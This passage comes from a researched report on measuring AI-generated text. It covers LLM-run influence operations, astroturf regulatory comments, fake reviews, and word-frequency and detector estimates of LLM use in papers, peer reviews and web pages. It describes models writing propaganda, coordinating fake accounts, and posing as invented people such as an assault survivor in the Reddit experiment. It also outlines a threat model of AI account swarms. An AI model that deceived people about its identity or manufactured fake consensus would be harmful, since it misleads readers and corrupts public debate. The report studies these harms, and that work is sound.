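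Finally, Wack and colleagues tested whether the extra volume had made the propaganda less convincing. They showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets made readers substantially more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) had found much the same in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, using articles that GPT-3 wrote for an experiment. About 24% of people who had read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 44% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47% of those who read the original.

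DCWeekly is a single site with no comparison group, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed when the operators adopted the LLM. A larger limitation is that their respondents were paid to read the articles, so the experiment measures the text's effect on readers but not how many people would have come across it.

The stories that did spread seem to have been different from the news items the LLM rewrote. The operation planted over a dozen carefully invented stories, including one that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and so did members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think the thousands of rewritten news items served mainly to make the site look real.

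Soon after the exposure, the operators set up several very similar sites. By March 2026, NewsGuard had linked 358 content farms to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

### Accounts that AI companies have banned

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish reports on accounts they have banned for running covert influence operations. The reports are valuable because the companies can read the operators' prompts, which outsiders cannot see.

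OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Its main product was an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. People in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told the model to hide any sign that the writer was Russian.

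OpenAI's models did not write the institute's articles, however. Investigators checked 36 that the site had linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. An operator who wants to look scholarly can copy real research, which is likely to be better than anything a model would produce. Most of the social media posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the case at the lower end of Category Three on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far they spread. Category Three means an operation was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

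Two months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs. OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The company has a stake in this subject because its business depends on data centres. Many Americans who object to them have no connection to China. The full *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that operators posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to many accounts automatically.

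An AI company may see only a small part of an influence operation, as a case from February shows. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned of the programme because the user wanted help editing these reports, and it could not have read the prompts sent to the other models.

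In 2025, Anthropic described a company that sold influence to several clients and used Claude both to write comments and to decide when each of its fake accounts should comment on, like or share a real person's post. The company ran more than 100 accounts, which reached tens of thousands of real ones, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). Anthropic thought the content looked like the work of state-linked clients but could not confirm it. Claude took over some of the work of the people who would otherwise have run the accounts, which may matter more than the comments it wrote.

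### Invented people on Reddit

The best measurement of what such accounts can do comes from University of Zurich researchers who ran some themselves. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted LLM-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without telling the people they were arguing with. Users there state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

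*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes the procedure. Software chose new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events, and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. In the third, the team used a model trained further on comments that had won deltas. The models wrote 16 drafts for each post, an LLM judge picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The reply went up after a delay of ten minutes to three hours so that it would not look automatic.

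| Comments written by | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs with the author's inferred details | 18% | 13–25% |
| LLMs with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| LLM trained on past winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The team commented on 1,061 posts and analyzed the 478 that were not later deleted. If the three groups were about the same size, the LLM comments received roughly 70 deltas. Personal details made almost no difference. The researchers write that no user voiced suspicion that a comment came from an AI.

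The comparison with people favors the LLMs, because the human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones, while each LLM comment was chosen from 16 drafts. The team partly addressed this by comparing the models with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments, and the version with personal details still did better than 99% of them.

The accounts also lied about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that they had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. First-hand experience is persuasive, and most honest users could not match an account that could invent whatever experience suited the argument. The experiment can't separate the models' skill at arguing from the advantage of lying. This weakens the claim that LLMs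 argue better than people, but it hardly matters for judging the danger, since a propagandist would lie too.

Forum members learned of the experiment in April 2025, when the moderators posted a message about it. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit sent the research team formal legal demands.

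### Comments to regulators

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution across much of Southern California, voted seven to five to reject rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of public comments on an agenda item, but it had received tens of thousands on this one.

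The Los Angeles Times later obtained public records showing that more than 20,000 of the comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The headline of Government Technology's reprint of the investigation, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, goes further than the evidence, because the reporters could not establish what the AI did. On its website, CiviClick offers help with writing individual letters instead of the identical form letters that such campaigns used to send, which could mean anything from correcting a resident's spelling to writing the whole letter.

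It is also unclear how many of the senders were real supporters. The district's cybersecurity staff wrote to a sample of them, about 175 people according to Planning Magazine. Five replied, and three of those said they knew nothing about the comment sent in their name. Their denials show that something went wrong, but even if the five were typical, the true share of senders who would say the same could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. With 97% of the sample silent, there is no reason to assume they were typical. CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted over half a million people. If so, only about 4% of them would have had to agree to produce the 20,000 comments.

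Sending comments in residents' names without asking them is deceptive, whether an LLM or a lobbyist wrote the comments. It is much harder to object to a letter that a resident asked an LLM to write, then read and signed. Someone could distinguish these cases by phoning the resident, but not by running a detector on the text.

District insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the flood of emails almost certainly influenced the vote. That is plausible given the narrow margin, but the board also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any such rules in court, and almost 40 local governments opposed them.

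In March 2026, state legislators asked California's attorney general to investigate an AI "astroturf" (fake grassroots) campaign, as CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports. By then, environmental groups were demanding an investigation of a second campaign against clean-air rules. According to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign That Used Residents Identities* (2026), that campaign used residents' identities without their consent.

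### Fake product reviews

There is less case evidence on reviews, and the clearest example concerns a company that supplied a tool for writing them. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought a complaint against Rytr, whose writing assistant had a feature for testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC, a user could enter a few words and receive a review full of details that the user had never mentioned. Some subscribers had produced hundreds of reviews, and a few had produced tens of thousands.

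No ordinary customer needs ten thousand reviews, so it is hard to think of an honest reason for the heaviest use. But these figures count only the reviews the tool generated. They don't show how many were posted or whether they affected what shoppers bought. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, cancelled the order, saying that the original complaint had been legally inadequate and that the order unduly burdened AI development.

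### Who gets caught

The way cases come to light affects which operators are documented. DCWeekly's operators published their model's notes by mistake, and the consultant behind the California campaign took credit for it in a sponsored article. An operator who proofreads and keeps quiet would not be exposed in either way. Yang and Menczer found an early network of 1,140 AI-run accounts on Twitter because some had posted a chatbot's standard refusal message. The number of similar networks that filtered out those messages cannot be known.

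The companies' reports depend less on carelessness, but each company sees only its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. None of the AI companies can see what someone does with a freely downloadable model on their own computer, though social media platforms can see the text posted there. The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from the previous eight months. CyberScoop quoted the company as saying that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but some of the most notable.

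These biases have opposite effects. If investigators mostly catch clumsy operators, the typical undetected operation is more skilled than the documented ones, and the small audiences in OpenAI's reports would understate the threat. The typical operation is less striking than the documented ones if companies mostly publish striking cases. Nobody can currently tell which effect is larger.

### Does cheap text increase misinformation?

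*Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, makes the best-known sceptical argument, which is that the cost of producing misinformation never limited it. False stories were already abundant and almost free, yet most people saw few of them because they got their news from mainstream outlets and were not looking for anything else. The minority who want such stories can already find more than they could read. Better writing would add little, on this view, because people share false stories that suit what they already think, even if the stories are crude fakes. Personalised messages would still have to reach their targets, and political messages usually change few minds.

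The 2024 elections seemed to support them. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated, although many commentators had expected a wave of AI fakes that year. An earlier Russian operation, Doppelganger, had tried AI-written articles on its fake news sites, but CyberScoop reports that Meta's analysts saw little sign of real users spreading material from those sites. The Burke Institute case also fits the argument, since its operators could fill a website by copying but lacked readers.

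Others reply that more groups can run an influence operation when text is cheap to produce. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to produce almost 1,000 items a week, or two or three each, at the height of its campaign around the 2016 American election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DCWeekly averaged about 650 articles a week, although many were plain copies. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a firm that tracks disinformation, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns. More sellers will make more attempts, which may not reach more readers, though occasionally one spreads as widely as the yacht story.

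AI-generated material has also made up a growing share of false content since 2024. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says that AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. O'Leary (2026), in *What's the harm?*, reports that Full Fact and the University of Westminster studied 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that people had viewed tens of millions of times. These figures aren't comparable with Meta's, and they are weak evidence about text because many of Full Fact's examples are videos. The AI share could also rise without any increase in the total amount of false content, if people who used to mislabel old photographs now generate new ones.

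*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) compares AI-generated posts with others among 91,452 posts that X users had flagged as misleading. The AI-generated posts were more often meant to entertain, and were slightly less believable and less harmful. They tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral, which suggests that an operator does not always need an existing audience. The study includes deepfake images and videos.

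The French audience figures are harder for the sceptics to explain. Few of those 23 million people can have been looking for machine-written news. Recommendation feeds showed it to them, so the publishers needed headlines that an algorithm would select, not existing demand. Simon, Altay and Mercier were right that distribution matters more than production, but publishers who can produce thousands of articles a day at almost no cost can gain distribution by publishing until the algorithm recommends some of them.

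The sceptical argument is also much weaker for comments and reviews than for news. Regulators have to accept public comments and shoppers look for reviews, so both already have an audience. Much of their effect depends on how many separate people appear to have written them. Faking that number well used to take a lot of work, because somebody had to write each comment individually or risk having the copies noticed.

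*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* tests the effect of rewording disinformation on social media. Campaigns have long had many accounts post the same message word for word, which exploits people's tendency to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly. The researchers had ChatGPT reword messages from two real American disinformation campaigns, so that each post appeared to be written independently. Readers who saw the reworded messages thought that more people believed the false story than readers who saw neither version did. The identical copies did not have this effect. The two versions differed little on most other measures, including belief. LLMs may therefore be better at making a false story seem widely believed than at persuading individual readers.

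In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI accounts that keep stable identities, remember past conversations, join real communities and adjust their tactics together. Most of these capabilities already exist separately. In Anthropic's 2025 case, a model coordinated more than 100 accounts, and the Zurich accounts argued competently for four months. No published case yet combines these capabilities at scale and shows a measured effect on opinion, though a swarm that worked as described would be very hard to document.

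## Estimating LLM use in scholarly writing from word frequencies

LLM use is easier to measure in scholarly writing than online because public archives hold millions of dated papers from before and after ChatGPT's launch. Researchers can compare the two periods to estimate the share of papers written with LLM help without identifying which ones. The latest estimate for biomedicine is about nine papers in ten, but this is weak evidence of deception because the method doesn't distinguish a translated paragraph from a fabricated paper.

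### Excess words

LLMs use some words, called marker words, more often than people do. Some are showy, such as "delves", and others are plain, such as "potential". People used "delves" before 2022, so finding it in one abstract does not prove that an LLM wrote it. But if the word suddenly appears in many times more abstracts than before, the way scientists write has changed.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths in the Covid pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, they projected each word's frequency in 2024 from its trend in 2021 and 2022. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected and "underscores"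 in almost 14 times as many. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

Scientific vocabulary also changes for ordinary reasons, usually because the subject matter changes. Kobak and colleagues found 190 words with unusual growth in 2021, almost all of them related to the pandemic or other subject matter, such as "respiratory". For 2024 they found 454, almost all of them style words and mostly verbs, such as "showcasing". A new disease would not explain why researchers across biomedicine started using these style words more in the same year.

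### From excess words to a share of papers

Let q be the share of papers that contain a marker word, p the share expected if nobody used LLMs, and β the share that an LLM helped to write. If r is the share of LLM-assisted papers that contain the word, then

q = (1 − β) × p + β × r

and therefore

β = (q − p) ÷ (r − p)

Nobody can observe r, because nobody knows which papers are LLM-assisted. But r cannot be more than 1, and putting 1 in its place makes the result as small as it can be. This gives a lower bound:

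β ≥ (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, apply this to the word "these" in abstracts from December 2025. The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicts that 33% of abstracts would contain it, and 50% did. The 17-point gap is already a lower bound, the kind Kobak and colleagues used, but it leaves out LLM-assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Only 67% of abstracts could gain the word, and 0.17 ÷ 0.67 is 0.25, so an LLM helped with at least a quarter of them.

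This bound is still too low if many LLM-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Researchers can tighten it by counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a set, since an abstract without "these" may well contain "crucial" or "notably". Kobak and colleagues tried two sets that shared no words. A set of 291 rare words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a set of ten common words gave 13.4. They concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

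A set can also include so many common words that nearly every human-written paper contains one too, and the formula then divides one tiny number by another. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore built sets of different sizes, discarded any whose standard error was above 2.5 points, and kept the one with the highest bound. For December 2025 abstracts, the 200 rarest words gave a bound of 11%, and the best set gave 68%. Almost every paper contained a word from the best sets, so r must have been close to 1, and the researchers treat the bound as an estimate of actual use.

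This makes a large difference. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate LLM use in 2024 abstracts at 31%, more than twice the earlier 13.5%, using the same 379 marker words on a somewhat different collection.

### Nine in ten biomedical papers

The study covered 1,194,287 open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, an American archive of full-text biomedical papers. The estimated share with signs of LLM use somewhere in the main text was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. By December 2025 it was 89%, with a standard error of three percentage points.

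Long sections give an LLM's favourite words more chances to appear, so Holzwarth and colleagues also took a random passage of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, from each section. These are the December 2025 estimates:

| Part of the paper | Signs of LLM use anywhere in it | Signs in a random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
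| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full main text | 89% | 40% |

A single edited paragraph can put a paper among the 89%. Judging by the 40% in the last row, many authors seem to have used an LLM on parts of a paper and left the rest alone, although a short passage edited by an LLM may also contain no marker words by chance. The difference between Methods and Discussion is plausible, because a Methods section often follows a set formula, while a Discussion has to make an argument in continuous prose.

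Countries differ even more than sections. For all of 2025, the estimates for full papers are 85% for South Korea, 82% for China, 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined estimate is 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest of the world. In 2022, 92% of papers from the English-speaking countries contained at least one of the marker words used in this comparison, compared with 79% of papers from other countries. By 2025, the shares were 96% and 95%.

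One explanation for this pattern is that people writing in a second language benefit more from LLMs. Kobak and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in 2024, point out that native speakers may use LLMs just as much but be better at noticing and deleting the odd words. They also found much less excess vocabulary in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* (7%) than in journals published by MDPI (21%). Some of that difference may come from slower publication at the prestigious journals, whose 2024 papers were more likely to have been written before their authors started using LLMs.

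Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full text of papers in Dimensions, a database that covers all disciplines. Gray cautiously assumed that use of each group of words would have kept growing at its fastest yearly rate from before 2023. In 2024, papers containing at least two of eight strong marker words still exceeded this baseline by about 730,000, or 12% of all papers. A change in what the database indexed could have produced the same rise, so Gray ran the same search for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs would not be expected to favour. The excess was only 0.6%.

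### Comparing papers with text that a model wrote

Another way around the unknown r is to have an LLM write some papers or reviews and measure its vocabulary directly. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT, then gave the model the same papers and reviewing instructions and had it write its own. From the two sets they estimated how often each adjective appears in human and in LLM sentences. They treated a newer collection of reviews as a mixture,

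(1 − α) × P + α × Q

where P describes human sentences, Q describes LLM sentences and α is the LLM share. For each value of α, one can calculate how probable the adjectives in the newer reviews would be:

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) × P(xᵢ) + α × Q(xᵢ)]

Here P(xᵢ) is the probability that a human would write a sentence with exactly the adjectives in sentence xᵢ, and Q(xᵢ) is the same probability for an LLM. The estimate is the α that maximizes L. Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures they had made themselves, with LLM shares from 0 to 25%, and its error never exceeded 2.4 percentage points.

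In a real collection, however, nobody knows which models and prompts the writers used, and Q depends on both. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, used a similar method on abstracts from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They had GPT-3.5 process older abstracts with the prompt "Revise the following sentences", which reduced the use of "is" in computer science abstracts by 14%. If "is" then became 7% rarer in real abstracts, half of them would seem to have gone through the model. But if the writers had used a prompt that led to heavier rewriting and cut "is" by 28%, the same 7% drop would imply that only a quarter had.

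Geng and Trotta estimated that ChatGPT had affected about 35% of computer science abstracts on arXiv in January 2024. A second study, by Liang's group, put the figure at 18% for the same archive and field a month later. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models, since use is unlikely to have halved in a month. Geng and Trotta themselves called their result an "impact" relative to one simple prompt and noted that it could in principle exceed 100%. Their comparisons between fields, such as the much smaller rise in mathematics than in computer science, are more reliable than the 35% estimate.

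### Testing the baselines

The marker-word method works without a prompt, but it requires an estimate of p, the share of papers that would contain the words if LLMs did not exist. Researchers can only extrapolate p from the years before 2023, and the extrapolation gets less reliable every year. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers and recovered the true level of LLM use to within two percentage points. However, the simulated human writers never changed their vocabulary, so the test could not show how accurate the method is if real writers change theirs.

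The effect could be large. In the country comparison, 95% of papers in 2025 contained a word from the set, and the published estimate of 68% implies an expected share of about 84%. If people had picked up some of these words from reading LLM text, so that 90% of papers would have contained one without any direct LLM use, the estimate would be (0.95 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90), or 50%. There is some evidence that people have begun to use LLM words in speech. Kobak and Holzwarth both expect such borrowing to be smaller and slower than direct LLM use, which seems reasonable, but neither measured it.

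Writers can also avoid the words. Gray found that the use of "delve" and similar words stopped growing or fell almost as soon as several studies publicised them in March and April 2024, while less well-known markers kept rising. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, similarly found that some terms declined between 2024 and 2025 while others kept increasing. Newer models may also use different words. Nobody knows whether avoidance, which makes the estimates too low, has a larger effect than imitation, which makes them too high. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents used LLMs for writing assistance, which suggests that the estimates are at least roughly right.

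The mixture method can fail even when the way people write hasn't changed. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran it on computer science abstracts from 2020 to 2022, almost all written before ChatGPT's release. It put the LLM share at 1.9% for ordinary papers but 13.1% for review papers, which summarise existing research. Review papers probably already contained many of the adjectives common in LLM text.

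Elazar and Antoniak corrected for this by subtracting the flags expected from human text and rescaling the rest, as one can with a detector's count of flagged essays. They estimated that LLMs generated 28% of review papers and 19% of other papers in 2025. Pangram's detector, which flagged nothing in their pre-LLM sample, gave 43% and 23%. Both methods show that LLM text is increasing and is more common in review papers, but their estimates are far apart.

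The error mattered because arXiv had announced in October 2025 that it would stop accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, citing LLM-generated content. Elazar and Antoniak calculate that LLM-generated papers of other kinds outnumber LLM-generated review papers by almost six to one, because review papers are a minority of all papers.

### Peer reviews

Liang and colleagues estimated the share of sentences in peer reviews that an LLM had written or substantially changed. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the share rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% in the reviews for 2024. It reached 9.1% at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, and 16.9% at EMNLP, where many reviewers study language models. They found no significant rise in the share for reviews at 15 journals of the *Nature* group.

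Liang and colleagues also tested which kinds of help the method detects. The estimate barely changed when ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar in older reviews, but the method counted text as LLM-generated when ChatGPT had expanded a reviewer's bullet points into full prose. They therefore don't claim that many reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews. Still, some of the patterns look like corner-cutting. The LLM share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, reviews whose writers reported low confidence, and reviews by people who replied less to the authors.

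Later estimates are higher. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied the same method to individual documents and counted those with an estimated LLM share above 15%. At the latest ICLR in its data, 27% of reviews passed that threshold, nearly double the year before, but only 3% of papers did. The 3% is compatible with very high figures for biomedicine, because a paper with one LLM-polished paragraph would show signs of LLM use and still fall below 15%. The counts for reviews are less certain than they look, because Liang and colleagues validated the method on large collections and a single short review contains few words to base an estimate on.

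For ICLR 2026, Pangram ran its own detector and classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated, and it found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, it also ran the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. The 10.6%, 27% and 21% figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. The first is a share of sentences, the second is the share of reviews with a substantial amount of LLM text, and the third is the share of reviews that seem to be entirely LLM text.

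LLM help may also affect which papers are accepted. Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. LLM-assisted papers were weaker on average, and LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general. After accounting for paper quality, Sharma and colleagues no longer found that LLM-assisted reviews favoured LLM-assisted papers.

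### Language help and misconduct

None of these methods show whether the LLM use they detect was wrong. Thelwall and Kousha call translation and language polishing with LLMs "a welcome development", and Geng and Trotta call generative AI "a great leveller". If a surgeon in Seoul runs a trial, has an LLM put the report into good English and checks the result, readers are probably no worse off. But a company that sells invented studies can use the same model and produce the same marker words.

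Disclosure rules don't separate the two cases very well either. Most publishers allow LLM help if authors acknowledge it, but Gray writes that the most widely accepted position exempts copyediting, so authors must decide whether their own use counts. One search found fewer than 500 papers that acknowledged using generative AI in 2023. Even Gray's cautious estimate, that between 1.15% and 1.63% of that year's papers used an LLM, implies tens of thousands. Most authors who used one evidently didn't disclose it, but nobody can tell how many of them were required to.

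### References that do not exist

Invented citations are better evidence of carelessness. LLMs sometimes make up plausible references to papers that don't exist, which anyone can check by searching for the title. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for them, so all the made-up references came from prompts that requested citations. An invented reference therefore suggests that the author asked a model for sources, not just polishing, and did not look them up.

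Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, used an LLM to remove references to non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some real references can't be found this way because they contain formatting errors or cite obscure sources, so they used the failure rate from before LLMs as a baseline and counted only the excess, much as Kobak and colleagues did with words.

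The failure rate was stable until late 2022 and then rose. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive used mainly by social scientists and lawyers. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the study's four archives took in about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, more than a year after marker words started to spread. This suggests that researchers began using LLMs to polish text well before they relied on them for sources.

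Fabricated papers with long lists of fake sources account for little of the increase. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references could not be found rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the share in which at least half could not be found rose by 0.02 points. Most authors with invented references seem to have accepted a few suggestions without checking them. They also tended to be less experienced and to work in smaller teams.

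Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in most of the papers in the same archive, so the great majority of LLM-assisted papers there probably contain no invented references. Their authors may still have missed wrong numbers or misdescribed results, which are much harder to find than a cited title that doesn't exist. An invented reference also doesn't prove that an LLM wrote the surrounding text, since an author can write the text and ask a chatbot only for something to cite. But on arXiv, papers whose abstracts had more LLM-style wording also had more invented references.

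Existing checks catch few invented references. ArXiv's moderators reject papers that contain them more often than other papers, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references still get through. They also followed 2,241 papers with unmatched references from their posting on bioRxiv, a biology archive, to their publication in journals. After peer review and editing, 85% of the invented references remained.

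## Estimating AI-written text on the web and in the news

About a quarter of public web pages with at least a paragraph or so of text contained text generated or edited by AI in August 2026, according to the most careful estimate so far. The share is higher among newly published pages, probably between a third and a half. Other published figures go as low as 10%, mostly because researchers counted different things. All of these figures are far below a well-known 2022 forecast by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026 (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*).

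### Existing pages and new pages

Most of these figures come from running a detector on a random sample of pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that archives a snapshot of the public web about once a month. The researchers scored each page with Open Pangram, a freely downloadable version of Pangram's detector, on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). They counted a page as AI text if it scored 0.2 or more, and 10% of pages in July 2026 met that threshold.

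A snapshot includes pages of every age, though, and nobody used ChatGPT to write a page in 2015. Between 10% and 15% of the pages had a publication date in their code, which let the researchers pick out those published since ChatGPT's launch. The detector flagged 35% of these. The two figures are compatible if roughly a quarter of all pages in the snapshot are that recent. If 26% are recent, and the detector flags 35% of those and 1% of older pages by mistake, it will flag

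0.26 × 35% + 0.74 × 1% ≈ 10%

of the total. However, dated pages are not typical, as Pew Research Center acknowledges. News stories and blog posts usually have a date, while a plumber's home page usually doesn't. If LLMs write more blog posts than home pages, 35% is too high for recent pages in general.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new pages, sampled from English pages that the Internet Archive, a digital library, first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. A commercial detector from Pangram classified about 35% of the pages from the end of that period as AI-generated or AI-assisted, its label for human writing with some AI involvement. The researchers ran the detector only on each page's longest paragraph and dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. Dropping those pages probably raised the figure,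 because AI text is less common on pages with little prose. But an old page that the Archive first saved in 2025 would have counted as new, which lowers the figure.

The match with Pew's 35% is partly coincidence, because Pew's figure covers everything published from late 2022 to July 2026, while Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers the first half of 2025.

The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite. Graphite analyzed 55,400 English articles and listicles in Common Crawl and found that about half of those published in early 2026 were primarily AI-generated. It averaged the results of three detectors, and for two of them it counted an article only if AI had written or assisted with more than half of it. This standard is stricter than Pew's, so the higher result must come mainly from the choice of pages. Graphite kept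 only pages labeled in their code as articles for search engines. Many such pages exist to attract search traffic, so their publishers have a reason to produce a lot of text cheaply.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the AI-generated share of all existing web pages in every language and corrects for detector errors.

| Study | Pages | What counts as AI text | Estimate |
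|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, any age, July 2026 | Detector score of 0.2 or more | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated since ChatGPT's launch | Detector score of 0.2 or more | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, first archived in the first half of 2025 | Longest paragraph AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Mostly AI-generated or AI-assisted | 50% |
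| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, any age, August 2026, at least 500 characters of text | AI-generated or AI-edited, after correcting for detector errors | 24% |

Every study in the table used at least one Pangram detector, so a weakness in Pangram's approach could affect all of them. Some of Pew's evidence for the trend, like the evidence from marker words, does not depend on a detector. On pages published since ChatGPT's launch, em dashes were about twice as common in 2026 as in early 2023, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" were almost three times as common.

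### Correcting for detector errors

The correction that recovers the true share of LLM-written essays from a detector's flags works for web pages too. If p is the true share, then

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and flags 10% of pages. If its false positive rate is 1%, the true share of AI-written pages is (10% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or 11.4%. If the false positive rate is 5%, the true share is (10% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 6.7%. If the false positive rate is 10%, all the flags could be mistakes.

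False positives matter much less when AI text is common. If the same detector flagged 35% of pages, the true share would be 43% with a 1% false positive rate and 40% with a 5% rate. The larger error would come from AI text that the detector missed.

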